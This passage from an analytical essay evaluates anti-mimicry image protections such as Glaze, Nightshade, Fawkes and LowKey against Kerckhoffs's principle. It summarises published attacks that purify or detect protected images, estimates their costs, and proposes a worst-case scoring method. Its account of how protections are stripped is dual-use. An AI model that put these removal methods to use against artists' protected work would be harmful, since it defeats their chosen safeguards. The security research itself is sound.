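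Even 5.6 bits is generous, because related models act as near-duplicate keys. A perturbation computed on one version of Stable Diffusion between 1.4 and 2.1 disrupts the others about as well, so an attacker only has to tell families apart. If the 50 models fall into eight families, 3 bits remain. The families aren't equally likely either. Suppose the attacker gives Stable Diffusion a 90% chance and splits the rest evenly among the other seven, so that each gets one chance in 70. Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty when some possibilities are likelier than others, is then

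0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 · log₂ 70 ≈ 0.14 + 0.61 = 0.75 bits

That is less than the toss of a coin. The figures are invented, but the published tools really have relied mostly on Stable Diffusion.

Counting surrogates as keys has a worse problem. A mismatch would stop a codebreaker, but this attacker wants his model to differ from the protector's surrogate. If the 50 models were unrelated and each side chose one at random, the attacker would miss the protector's choice 98% of the time. A longer list would weaken the protection further. It would stop a random guesser half the time with two unrelated candidates, and almost never with as many candidates as a cipher has keys.

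The protector can avoid this only through transfer, by computing a perturbation that also disrupts many models other than her surrogate. But the better the perturbation transfers, the less the attacker gains from learning which surrogate she used, since he has to switch to a model outside the affected group either way. The surrogate's identity is most valuable to an attacker who needs that exact model, for instance to reconstruct the perturbation and subtract it. Against him, it works as a secret key of at most 5.6 bits.

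### Private surrogates and randomness for each picture

A protector could train her own surrogate and never publish it. Its weights have too many possible settings for anyone to list, but this only partly answers the objection about size, because most of those settings are useless to her. A perturbation computed on the private model has to disrupt the public model that the attacker runs, so the two models must respond similarly to small changes. A private model unlike any public one would therefore protect images poorly, even though it would be hard to guess. If the private model does resemble public ones, a related public model may serve the attacker nearly as well as the original.

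She would also have to run the tool on a server, because a program that computes gradients on the user's own computer has to contain the model or something close to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues took the surrogates of Fawkes, a tool for portrait photos, from its public release. The group that made Fawkes later made Glaze.

The other option is randomness. Glaze already changes each artwork differently, and the difference could come from the picture's content or from the decoy style. The content is not secret, because every published copy shows it. The tool draws the decoy style at random from a quarter of the ranked candidates. If there were 1,000 candidates, it would draw from 250, which would give about 8 bits of randomness per picture.

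Eight fresh bits per picture would hinder an attacker who had to guess them each time, but GLEAN, LightShed and BridgePure instead learned from examples what the tool's changes have in common, which the random draw doesn't affect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness for each user might stop an attacker from applying what was learned from one user's photos to another's. They add that existing tools for faces lacked such randomness in 2021, that designing a tool with it was an open problem, and that it would not stop an attacker who waits for better models.

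### What ordinary use gives away

Everyone who downloads the same version of a tool gets the same surrogate, so the surrogate is shared like the army codebook that Kerckhoffs objected to. The tool's output can also expose its users even if nobody identifies the surrogate, as the study of portrait photos shows most clearly.

Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, alter the photos people post of themselves. They are meant to stop a company that builds a face recogniser from those photos from identifying the same people in unaltered pictures, such as security camera footage. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they protected all of one celebrity's online photos and none of the other 529 celebrities' photos, and they averaged the results across 20 runs. A standard recogniser misidentified the protected person 55% to 77% of the time,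 compared with 8% for unprotected people.

One of the two attackers ran Fawkes and LowKey on photos of other people, then trained a recogniser to treat each original and its altered version as the same person. The recogniser's error rate for protected people was no higher than for anyone else. He started from a version of the recogniser that Fawkes had originally used as its surrogate, so he did not need to avoid the surrogate. The only photos he needed of the person he wanted to identify were the protected ones.

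The researchers also trained a detector on photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It flagged 99.8% of the photos that the tools had altered, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. A detector trained only on Fawkes was about 99.4% accurate on LowKey. One trained only on LowKey was 71.9% accurate on Fawkes and missed more than half of the altered photos. Such a detector could let a company discard altered photos, as LightShed does, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that it could also draw police attention to people who try to hide.

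*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* found similar traces in artworks altered by Glaze and Nightshade. Its detection test used only nine pictures in different styles, each in four versions: clean, altered by Glaze, altered by Nightshade, and altered by both. It used one detector, LightShed, which was built for these tools. The test is enough to show that the traces exist, but not how often an attacker would find them in practice.

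A trace of this kind points to the tool, not the surrogate. But if every copy of a version contains the same surrogate, an attacker who recognises the version and has taken the program apart once knows the supposed key for every picture its users have posted.

### Pictures that nobody can take back

The other attacker in the study by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues collects photos, waits until somebody releases a better recogniser, and runs it on them. He doesn't need to know that any protection tool exists.

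The researchers describe the contest as a game in which, each round, people post newly altered photos and the company adds them to its collection. Suppose that in round 10 the company finds a training method that resists all the protections used up to round 9. Because faces change slowly, it can build its recogniser from the photos of the first nine rounds alone, and later improvements to the protection tool make no difference. The company has to succeed only once, so the protector's perturbation has to work against every method that anyone will discover for as long as the face stays recognisable.

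The first release of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on its own surrogate. The April 2021 release raised the error rate on its new surrogate to 100% and also worked against several older recognisers. It did not work against MagFace, a recogniser from March 2021, or CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but had a weaker effect on the fine-tuned CLIP, where the error rate was 16%, about twice the rate for unprotected photos.

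These dates slightly weaken the argument about waiting. MagFace and CLIP came out before the second release of Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The tools failed against models unlike their surrogates, whether or not those models were new.

A separate test addresses the effect of time more directly. The researchers altered ordinary photos, with a budget of 16/255, to fool four image classifiers from 2015 or earlier. The correct label never appeared among the four models' combined top five guesses for the altered photos, compared with 93% of the time before the changes. On the same altered photos, a later model from December 2015 had the correct label in its top five 36% of the time, and one from October 2020 had it 86% of the time, against 97% on unaltered photos. The trend was uneven (one 2019 model scored 61%). The test also concerns fooling finished classifiers, not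 spoiling training. Still, most of the effect was gone after five years, even though nobody had designed the later models to resist these changes.

In *Why I attack*, Nicholas Carlini (2024), a security researcher who co-wrote both the study of face photos and the one by Hönig and colleagues that broke Glaze, compares altered pictures to encrypted data. If someone broke AES, the standard cipher, its users could switch to another, but the enormous amount of AES-encrypted data already on the internet would become readable. Similarly, a later version of an image-protection tool does nothing for pictures already posted. He concludes that researchers should publish attacks on such tools at once, since every day of delay leads more people to post pictures under a protection that has already failed.

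A defender of the surrogate as key might object to the comparison with a broken cipher, since she only claimed that the protection could survive a leak. Replacing a leaked cipher key also protects only later messages. But more depends on a shared surrogate than on a key used for a single message. Two people who write to each other can use a new key every time, so that a leak exposes one message, while a leaked surrogate affects every picture that every user posted with that version.

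Artists can protect their old pictures again and replace them online, although archives may keep the old copies. New work, which an artist may care about most, gets the new protection from the start. But an attacker who has an old file can compare it with the new one, and two different alterations of the same picture give him more information than one.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a similar case, in which half of a person's photos carried the first version of Fawkes and half carried the second. The error rate on the second version's surrogate was 6%, compared with 100% when the second version was used alone. A face recogniser of this type needs only one good photo of each person to find a match. Style mimicry takes around 20 pictures, so an artist who replaces most of her portfolio may do better than that test suggests. The Glaze website cites the same study and says Glaze is not a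 permanent solution, because a future algorithm could leave previously protected art vulnerable.

### A picture that everyone must be able to see

Even if the surrogate passed every test, it would still differ from a cipher key, which the intended reader needs to recover the message. An artist wants strangers to see her picture, so every visitor to her page receives x + δ, which looks almost the same as the original, and nobody uses the surrogate to view it. The protection depends on AI models misreading an image that people read correctly.

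Keeping the surrogate secret can't protect photos by itself, because a model that responded to pictures as people do would work whatever the surrogate was. Results with CLIP hint at this. The researchers didn't need to know the surrogate to use CLIP, and even before they trained it on faces, its error rate rose only from 17% on clean photos to 29% under LowKey, a much smaller increase than for the face recognisers. CLIP isn't immune, however, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that someone could compute a perturbation against it.

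A key in an image protection can therefore guard only something narrower than the picture. Researchers have built several protections with real keys or real randomness, and the useful question for each is what a person without the secret cannot do.

### Keyed overlays

In *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy* (2021), Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues consider someone who stores photos with an online service but doesn't want the service to run face recognition on them. The owner should still be able to recognise the photos when browsing and restore the originals.

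Their first scheme adds the same perturbation to many photos, and its failure illustrates leakage in use. The photos share only the perturbation, so someone with several of them can estimate it and largely remove it. A commercial recogniser identified about 6% of the altered faces before removal, 60% after removal based on five photos, and about 70% after removal based on ten or more.

The second scheme gives every photo its own alteration. The owner holds a secret 128-bit key and a small set of ordinary pictures, 30 in the tests. For each photo, the program feeds the key and the photo's name into AES and uses the output to choose three or four of the pictures, cut them into blocks and shuffle them. The program then averages the shuffled pictures and blends the result into the photo. Choosing four pictures from a set of ten, with twelve blocks in each, gives about 10³⁷ possible overlays.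 The paper gives 7.3 × 10³¹, apparently because of an error in the formula. The owner can regenerate any overlay from the key and subtract it.

Kerckhoffs would have recognised this as a key because it is random and separate from the design. The researchers let the opponent know the set of pictures, and tested an opponent who trains on altered photos without the key. On a collection of small photos in 200 classes, a classifier was right about 65% of the time on clean photos. After training on altered photos as well, it was right about 32% of the time on altered ones, which is about half the normal rate but far above the 0.5% expected from guessing.

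The key protects the original photo. Someone with the key can restore the photo almost perfectly, while anyone else has to work with the blend. But this works only if the overlay is strong. At the setting that Rajabi and colleagues recommend, the photo contributes only 45% of each pixel's value and the overlay contributes the rest. That may suit a private photo archive, but an artist could hardly show her work that way. The researchers also say that such schemes can't yet offer provable guarantees as encryption does. The altered photo must still be recognisable to people, and it is hard to measure how much information it gives a classifier.

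### A lock for datasets

*Learnability Lock* (Peng and Chen, 2022) considers an owner who wants to sell access to a labelled image dataset. Anyone may download an altered version, but a classifier trained on it should be useless. Paying customers get a key that restores the original images.

In the simpler of their two versions, the key has two numbers for every pixel value and every class of picture, a multiplier w close to 1 and an offset b close to 0. Locking a pixel value x gives

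x′ = w · x + b

and unlocking gives x = (x′ − b) / w. With x = 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, w = 1.01 and b = −0.012, the locked value is 0.594. The difference is about one and a half brightness levels out of 255. Limits on w and b keep every change within the budget. For CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 values each and come in ten classes, the key consists of 61,440 numbers. The other version uses a small neural network for each class and needs about 30,000.

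The tool chooses these numbers by training, not at random. The training finds changes that make the classes very easy to tell apart, so that a classifier learns to rely on the changes and ignores the content. A standard classifier was right 91.6% of the time after training on clean pictures, 12.4% after training on locked ones and 90.7% after training on unlocked ones. Peng and Chen also made a second lock for the same pictures and tried to open one lock with the other's key. Accuracy stayed below 20%, so one customer's leaked key doesn't open every copy.

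The protection is weaker against someone who has no key but trains a classifier to resist small changes to images. Accuracy then reached 65.5% for the simpler version and 71.8% for the other. Earlier, keyless protections allowed roughly 85%, and this kind of training reaches 87% on clean images. Peng and Chen also tested an opponent who knows the type of transformation but not the numbers used in it, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. Tailoring the training to the transformation worked worse than the general method.

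So the key prevents people without it from recovering the exact originals, which is the protection customers pay for, but they can still train a mediocre classifier on the locked images. The key is also vulnerable if originals leak along with their locked versions. Peng and Chen argue that one such pair isn't enough to recover the key. In the simpler version, though, each pixel position has only two unknowns for a whole class, so two pairs from that class would be enough to solve for them, apart from rounding. BridgePure also relied on leaked pairs, and succeeded with a handful of paintings.

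### A secret that only the service checks

Purification defeats most protections, so Li, Zong and colleagues propose a way to detect it in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (ICCV 2025). Their method, Anti-Tamper Perturbation, combines an ordinary protective perturbation with a hidden message. An online service that generates pictures of people checks the message before accepting a photo. If someone has compressed, resized or otherwise cleaned the photo, the message is damaged and the service rejects the photo.

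To keep the message and the perturbation from overwriting each other, the method converts the photo into frequencies and uses a random mask to assign each of the 786,432 frequency values to one or the other. With half assigned to each, there are roughly 2^786,000 possible masks, far more than the number of keys any cipher needs.

The researchers tested what happens when parts of the secret leak. When the attacker knew every setting except the mask, his cleaning damaged about half of the message's bits, which is as bad as guessing, and the check caught him. When he knew the mask but had the wrong size for the blocks in which the method converts the photo, the damage was about 32% and the check caught him again. When he knew both, he could clean the protective part and leave the message intact. The rate of successful protection, which had been 100% against ordinary purification, fell to 33%.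 (The method counts every refused request as a success, so the 100% reflects how well the check detects cleaning.)

Judged by size, this is the best key in the group. It works because the service holds it and uses it to check photos, as a bank checks a signature. The key protects only that check and adds no protection to the photo itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who generates pictures on his own computer avoids the check, which leaves the method as an ordinary protective perturbation. They regard that attacker as outside the service's responsibility and note that he needs a more powerful machine. The check is also useful only if the service refuses photos that carry no message, since otherwise an attacker could submit a photo from before its owner joined.

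### Random choice with public odds

A secret can also be useful when it has only a few possible values. *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017) models a user who posts photos and a face recogniser as players in a game. The user chooses how to perturb a photo, and the recogniser chooses how to process it before identifying the face, for example by blurring it or adding noise. Each player knows all the other's options, but not which one the other picked. The score is the share of faces that the recogniser identifies correctly.

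They measured the scores on 4,820 photos of 366 people, using a recogniser that was 87.8% accurate on unaltered photos. The user had six options, including one perturbation hardened against blurring and another hardened against all the recogniser's processing steps together. The table gives the recognition rates for these two, and for a user who picks the first 61% of the time and the second 39%.

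| Recogniser's processing | Hardened against blur | Hardened against everything | Random mix, 61% to 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8.6% | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| Blur | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Cropping | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| All steps combined | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

A user who always uses the same perturbation does best with the one hardened against blur, and the recogniser can then reach 8.6% by adding noise. With the random mix, the recogniser cannot average more than 7.3%, whatever it chooses. The user can publish the odds, because this limit holds even if the recogniser knows them. Only the outcome for each photo has to stay secret, and that is less than one bit of information.

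The table also shows how much protection that bit adds. If the recogniser learned every outcome, it would use noise on one group of photos and blur on the other, and its accuracy would rise from 7.3% to about 9%. The secret therefore accounts for less than 2 points of the roughly 80-point drop in accuracy, and the perturbation itself causes the rest. This is good by Kerckhoffs's standard, because losing the secret would barely weaken the protection.

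The guarantee holds only if both players in the game use the same known recogniser (the matched case) and the user knows all of the recogniser's options. Oh and colleagues show that a user who doesn't know about the noise step expects a rate of at most 5.8% but gets 8.6%. They discuss extending the game to unknown models but did not test it.

A protector could apply the same idea to surrogates. She takes two unrelated families of models and tosses a coin for each picture to decide which family to compute the perturbation on. Whichever family the attacker uses, about half of her pictures will disrupt it, even if she tells everybody that she tosses a coin. But a face recogniser in the game makes its choice without finding out whether it was right, whereas someone who imitates a style can look at the result and try again. He can find out by trial which pictures disrupt his model, and train on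 the rest. A perturbation computed on both families at once has a weaker effect on each, but it leaves him no unaffected half to train on, and it needs no secret.

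## The case for protections that fall short of the principle

A protection can be worthless by Kerckhoffs's standard and still spare some artists some harm. The Glaze team defended its tool on that ground in 2024, in a public note answering Hönig and colleagues, who had got past it with ordinary image tools. The team likened Glaze to anti-virus scanners, network firewalls and email spam filters, which are useful although nobody guarantees that they will stop future attacks. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

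1. AI mimicry is harming artists now.
2. Most people who copy art will not adapt to a protection.
3. A protection raises the cost for those who do adapt, which deters some of them.
4. Artists know the tool's limits and do not rely on it too much.
5. An imperfect tool is therefore worth releasing.

The team states that artists suffer daily harm and understand the protections' limits. Its argument also depends on implicit claims about attackers, because a tool that every copier gets around would not prevent any harm.

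Everyone in this dispute accepts that AI-generated images harm artists. In Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works*, Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and video games, says several would-be clients left her waiting list and used AI-generated pictures instead, often in a style like hers. The Glaze team argues that laws and court rulings may take years to arrive, so even a few years of protection would be worth something.

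Kerckhoffs told officers who were content with a few hours of secrecy that some messages stay sensitive for longer. The same is true of an artist's style, but a delay is worth more to the artist than to a besieged commander, because she keeps getting commissions each year that no good imitation is on the market.

### Virus scanners and posted pictures

The maker of a virus scanner can update it on the computer it protects, so that computer can be safe from a new virus the day after it appears. The Glaze team reacted just as fast, announcing version 2.1 for download on the day it published the note. But the update only helps pictures that artists process afterwards, since nobody can patch a copy that someone has already downloaded.

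The team expects artists to protect their old pictures again when needed. According to Zakuga, cloaking a single image can take hours. At two hours per picture, protecting a portfolio of 100 again would take more than eight days of computing time after every major update.

Users can also see when a spam filter fails, because the unwanted message reaches their inbox, and they can report it to the filter's maker. But an artist can't see when somebody removes the protection from her pictures in private, and the Glaze program sends its makers nothing except a periodic check for updates.

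The failures also differ in scale. A spam filter that misses one message in twenty still blocks the rest, but someone who builds a good remover for a protection tool can use it on the pictures of everyone who relied on that tool. The comparison with virus scanners therefore fits work an artist has yet to publish, but applies poorly to her existing portfolio.

### Who adapts, and what it costs

No study has counted how many mimics try to get around a protection. Hönig and colleagues expect mimics to be determined, because anyone who ignores an artist's request not to use her work has already shown ill intent and may try several tools.

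*Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that three people scraped Cara, a platform for artists with 1.5 million registered users, in August 2026, even though Cara tags its pages to ask AI developers to stay away. One of them took over 12 million images, then apologised and deleted them when he saw how upset the artists were. A copycat who had never scraped a website before did it with the help of generative AI. As far as the report shows, neither had studied any protection tool.

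So it is plausible that most people who collect pictures in bulk will not adapt. But a copier who does not adapt may still succeed. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned a model on art protected with Glaze, using a standard script, and found that this could work. The copycat at Cara also shows that an unskilled person can now use an AI model to make up for missing skills. Pleimling and colleagues say that a low-skilled attacker could clean pictures with an ordinary image editor, as they did.

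The premise about cost is easier to check. Let F be the one-off cost of building a remover, N the number of images it cleans, and c the cost of running it on one image. Then

cost per image = F / N + c

Using a single RTX 3090 graphics card, Zhao and colleagues took about four hours to train their purifier and about one minute to clean each image. The table applies these figures to three attackers. A mimic needs around 20 pictures, and the scraper takes as many as the first scraper at Cara did.

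| Attacker | Images cleaned (N) | Training time per image (F / N) | Total time per image | Computing time for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimic who trains his own remover | 20 | 12 minutes | 13 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes |
| One of 1,000 mimics who share a remover | 20,000 between them | under 1 second | about 1 minute | about 20 minutes each |
| Scraper | 12 million | almost nothing | about 1 minute | 200,000 hours |

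Without protection, the mimic needs computing time only for fine-tuning, which Shan and colleagues reported took 18 minutes. If he has to train his own remover, the job takes over four and a half hours, which might put off someone with a passing interest. If somebody else has posted a trained remover, the job takes 38 minutes, and he can spend most of that time away from his desk. If such a card rents for 20 cents an hour, cleaning 20 pictures costs about 7 cents with a shared remover and less than a dollar if he trains his own.

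General-purpose editors reduce F to zero for the mimic because their makers have already paid for the training. He also doesn't have to find anyone who shares a remover. The cost per image can still be significant, and Pleimling and colleagues used GPT-4o on only some of their images because of its price. But a mimic with 20 pictures would pay much less than researchers running eight case studies.

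Some removers are harder to share. Wang and colleagues trained BridgePure on pairs of protected and unprotected paintings by the artist whose style they wanted to recover, so an attacker might have to pay F again for every artist. Training a remover for general photos took them about a day on one A100, a much more expensive card, and cleaning each photo then took about two seconds. Their remover for paintings required four such cards. They still consider the cost no obstacle because it is spread over an unlimited number of images of the same kind. A remover they trained on paintings protected by Mist also worked on paintings protected by Glaze, so an attacker need not train a new remover for every protection tool.

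Once F disappears, a protector can only hope to raise c, which she can do to some extent. Park and colleagues trained PDM, their protective generator, against an imagined attacker who first compresses or resizes the picture or adds noise to it. These operations take almost no time, so a perturbation that survives them forces the attacker to use a generative purifier, which takes about a minute per picture. That is a nuisance for 20 pictures but a real expense for millions.

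The scraper's 200,000 hours would take one card almost 23 years, or 100 cards 83 days. At 20 cents an hour, they would cost $40,000. A volunteer collecting pictures for a public dataset would probably not pay that, and the protection would still be in the pictures when somebody trained on them. Ben Zhao, one of the developers of Glaze and Nightshade, told Scientific American that extra costs of this kind might persuade AI companies to pay for licences.

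But a careful scraper can reduce this cost. If 1% of the pictures are protected and a detector can find them, he has to clean only 120,000 images, which takes 2,000 hours and costs $400. LightShed's detection results suggest he could also discard them. Zhao and colleagues' simpler purifier, VAE-Trans, takes about an hour to train and adds no further steps per image, though it usually restores edits less well than EditorClean does.

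A scraper may weaken the protection without meaning to, because storing pictures in bulk normally involves compressing and shrinking them, which Nasyrov and colleagues found undid about half of Glaze's effect. The argument that these protections make misuse harder therefore applies only to people who collect or train on pictures without cleaning, filtering or heavily compressing them. The protections do little for an artist whom somebody has decided to imitate, although Glaze was made for such artists.

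### The false sense of security

Hönig and colleagues conclude that the tools they tested "only provide a false sense of security". They reason that press coverage leads artists to trust the tools, and that no tool lets an artist check how vulnerable her own work is. An artist might then publish pictures she would otherwise have held back, leaving her work easier to copy than if the tool had never existed. They also consider the visible damage to the artwork a drawback. The LightShed researchers similarly say in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security '25* (2025) that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection".

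In its reply, the Glaze team summarises the key message of Hönig and colleagues as a call not to develop or release tools that are imperfect or may break later, and as the claim that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". The critics' paper does not support this summary. Hönig and colleagues never ask anyone to stop developing or releasing tools. They urge alternative protections, including non-technical ones, and ask that widely publicised tools give users "exceptionally high degrees of confidence in their efficacy". No current tool meets that standard, so a reader could infer that none should have been released, but Hönig and colleagues do not draw that conclusion.

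They do say that insecure tools can leave artists worse off, because such tools "may mislead artists to believe it is safe to release their work". But this applies only to artists who would have been more cautious without the tools. An artist who would have posted the same pictures anyway loses only computing time and some picture quality. The dispute therefore depends on how much the tools change what artists post.

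The study by Nasyrov and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many more pictures an artist can post because of Glaze before it stops helping her. People picked 57.4% of the generated pictures as good matches for an artist's style when the artist's work was unprotected, 26.5% when it was protected with Glaze, and 45.5% when it was protected with Glaze and then compressed. If these figures represent the chance that mimicry succeeds, and harm also grows in proportion to the number of pictures posted, Glaze helps her as long as it doesn't lead her to post more than about 2.2 times as many pictures. If a website compresses her uploads, the limit is about 1.26 times as many.

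Real harm doesn't grow evenly with the number of pictures posted. Someone with 200 pictures online already has ten times as many as a mimic needs, so posting more changes little. The danger is greatest for an artist with only a few pictures online, because the tool encourages them to post enough to make mimicry possible.

Many artists have to post their work online to win commissions. Putting it behind a login or paywall to stop scrapers would limit their audience, as Scientific American notes. No survey has measured how many artists would post their work even without protection, but if most would, a false sense of security does less damage than critics fear.

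### What artists know about the limits

The Glaze team wrote in its reply that most or all artists understand that protecting their work is an ongoing battle, but it cited no survey. In their 2023 paper, Shan and colleagues of the Glaze team do say they tell artists that Glaze is an impermanent solution that future attacks could defeat, and the website carries a similar warning.

But the website also lists screenshots, resizing and compression among the things that don't break Glaze. A reader of both passages would expect trouble from some future algorithm, but not from the site where she uploads her picture today.

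Zakuga fits the team's description of its users. She knows that the tools may stop working, calls the visible changes a "necessary sacrifice" and considers the tools the best solution available for now. On Zhao's advice, she runs each picture through Nightshade and then Glaze. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, later found that this combination makes protected pictures easier to detect. A user can understand that a tool is temporary and still have no way of knowing something like this.

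The largest relevant survey is *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024). Of the 169 artists in it who had taken some action against AI, 71% used Glaze. Others had moved to platforms they thought protected them better, for instance from Instagram to Cara. The survey team included developers of Glaze, as UC San Diego's *How can visual artists protect their work from AI crawlers?* notes. These figures don't show what the artists believe about Glaze.

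The survey's questions about robots.txt come closer. This is a file in which a website asks crawlers to leave some or all of its pages alone, and crawlers can ignore it. Of the artists surveyed, 59% had never heard of it. They seem to learn quickly, since 113 of 119 had a basic grasp of how it works after a short explanation. Artists generally doubted that AI companies would respect the file, yet many described it with words such as "block" or "stop", as if crawlers had to comply.

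Even an artist who understands the general limits can't tell how they apply to a particular picture. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) reports that protection differs between artworks by much more than the chance variation between training runs, even when the perturbations are equally visible. If a setting is too weak, the artist posts the picture believing it is safer than it is, and if it is too strong, she degrades the picture unnecessarily. The paper therefore proposes predicting the protection for each artwork before the artist posts it. Artists would then know more about how well a picture is protected against the attacks they can foresee, but not against later ones.

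### When secrecy helps

The Glaze team also keeps its code closed to make it harder for attackers to adapt, and two theories of secrecy help to judge whether that can work for such a widely used tool. *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) contrasts the slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the military saying "loose lips sink ships". It announces Swire's article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which tries to work out when each is right.

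One variable in Swire's model, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. The model rates such factors as high or low without putting numbers on them, according to a review in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). A hidden defence is most useful against a single attack, when the attacker has no chance to apply what he learned, and it loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly. Secrecy helps surveillance a great deal, because people who don't know that someone is listening keep talking.

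Glaze and Nightshade have millions of downloads, and anyone with a copy can practise attacking the protection on his own pictures. He can tell immediately whether it worked from what his model generates. In Swire's terms, L is high and he can repeat the attack without limit.

L should be lower for Nightshade, which targets companies training large models from scratch. A company might not notice the damage until after an expensive training run, and might not know which pictures caused it. Secrecy could delay its response, but detectors such as LightShed remove much of that advantage by finding the pictures before training starts.

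An artist who alters her pictures with a secret method that nobody else uses is at the other extreme. Training a remover for 30 pictures would hardly be worth the effort, so her case is close to Swire's single attack. But a general-purpose image editor may remove the protection on the first attempt without learning anything about her method, in which case keeping the method secret doesn't help.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, goes further than Swire in questioning the principle. He describes security as a game in which each player has a type (their habits and methods) and some secrets, like the cards in a poker hand. In cryptography, the algorithm is the type and the key is the secret, so Kerckhoffs's principle requires that everyone know the type. Pavlovic points out that people routinely ignore the principle. For example, a child-proof lock usually has no key, and it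 works because toddlers can't figure out the mechanism.

Pavlovic's example of DVD copy protection is the closest precedent for Glaze. Every disc had to contain its own key to be playable, so the designers hid the key and relied on most buyers not knowing where to look. Pavlovic says this obscurity stops working from time to time, and the industry restores it by adding new features or taking distributors of copying software to court. He concludes that security by obscurity is an ongoing process like the rest of security, which is almost exactly the Glaze team's position.

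The DVD precedent also shows how such protection ends. A few people worked out the system, and everyone else could use their program without any expertise, much as mimics can share a tool that removes an image's protection. The industry could at least sue someone, although in 2004 a court dismissed its case over the best-known program. Artists are in a weaker position, because the program that removes their protection may be an ordinary image editor with millions of legitimate users.

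In Pavlovic's model, two players fight over territory, and a defender who only pushes back at the border loses, because the attacker can see where the defence is weakest. A defender who gives up some ground to observe the attacker's moves wins in the long run, as long as the attacker keeps moving into that ground. The Glaze team can't easily do this, because its program runs offline and the team learns what attackers do with it only if they report it.

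Researchers do report it, and *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* uses a game-theoretic model to explain why that matters. In the model, hackers choose which systems to examine, and only closed systems have a cost to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, and bad hackers exploit them. If bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw, they are more willing to bear the cost, so a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by a bad hacker. Secrecy also doesn't keep everyone away, since if five hackers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1%.

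Two of the model's assumptions fit Glaze poorly. The first is that the owner can fix a reported flaw, but a fix to Glaze does nothing for pictures already online. The second is that bad hackers have more to gain than good ones. Breaking Glaze saves a mimic at most a few hours, while a researcher can get a publication from it, which may be why academics were behind both attacks listed on the Glaze website. The model's warning would apply more strongly to a company that wanted millions of protected pictures, since it could profit from a removal tool and would have no reason to tell anyone about it.

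Some critics agree with the Glaze team about the continuing contest between attacks and protections. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who co-wrote the LightShed paper, told the University of Cambridge that the attack was a chance to "co-evolve defenses" with the developers of protection tools.

### Help from the developers of image models

In 2023, Salman and colleagues, who built PhotoGuard, proposed a way to avoid guessing the attacker's model. Companies that develop large image models would offer a service that lets people and image-hosting sites protect pictures against those companies' own models. The companies would also train each new model to react badly to the old perturbations. A deliberately trained reaction to a pattern is called a backdoor.

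The plan would make an unknown target known, at least for the companies that took part. Protection would no longer depend on transfer, because the service would compute the perturbation on the actual model. It would not depend on secrecy either, because the developer could announce the pattern and the model would still react to it. Because the model would adjust to the picture, the plan also addresses the problem of old pictures, which no update to Glaze can do.

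The scheme would fail if an attacker could use a model without the backdoor. He could choose one from a company that had not joined, or an older open model that he had already downloaded. He might also be able to remove the backdoor from an open model by training it further. Access to a single editor outside the scheme would be enough, because he could clean the pictures with it and then use whichever model he preferred. The developers of general-purpose editors would therefore have to join too, not only those whose models people use for mimicry.

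No developer of a major image model appears to have set up such a service by December 2026. The newest protection methods still rely on open models, and Park and colleagues computed theirs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022. Developers have little reason to volunteer, since they would pay for the service and the extra training and end up with a model that fails by design on some of its users' pictures. A company that runs its model on its own servers could more simply refuse to edit pictures that their owners had registered.

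Legal pressure could change this, but some current rules favour AI developers. Nanda reports that guidelines issued in Singapore in July 2026 allow organisations developing generative AI to collect publicly available data without consent. Salman and colleagues called their plan a "techno-policy" approach, but so far neither the technology nor the policy it needs is in place.

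## What testing under full attacker knowledge should involve

To decide whether an imperfect protection is worth its drawbacks, an artist needs to know how much of it remains after someone tries to get around it. The usual score doesn't measure this, because it comes from running the protected picture straight through the surrogate model. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests a stricter test, in which the attacker knows everything except a key. For pictures, the test must also account for the attacker's choice of model.

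### A worst-case score

Let d(P, M) be the disruption a protection causes when the attacker cleans the picture with purifier P and then uses target model M. P can also be "none". Disruption is how far his result falls short of the best he could have got from the unprotected picture. Then:

usual score = d(none, surrogate)

worst-case score = minimum of d(P, M) over every purifier P and target model M he could choose

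Every combination of model and purifier is compared with the same reference because evading the protection can worsen the attacker's results. If he has to switch to a poorer model or use a purifier that blurs the picture, that loss counts toward the protection's effectiveness.

The table compares two invented protections, both computed on model A. Zero means no disruption and 100 means a useless result.

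| Target model | X | X, purified | Y | Y, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the surrogate) | 80 | 15 | 45 | 25 |
| B (a close relative) | 75 | 12 | 40 | 22 |
| C (unrelated) | 5 | 4 | 30 | 20 |

X beats Y by 80 to 45 on the usual score but loses by 4 to 20 on the worst-case score. Averaging all six combinations would hide this weakness, because X would average 32 and Y 30, even though anyone can get past X by using model C.

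The rankings of real protections change in the same way. Of the six protections that Zhao and colleagues tested, AdvPaint disrupted the surrogate editor most, but it was nearly tied for last after the attacker used the study's best purifier. PhotoGuard rose from third to first, but it was also among the three protections that altered the pictures most visibly, so a fair comparison would have to hold visible change equal.

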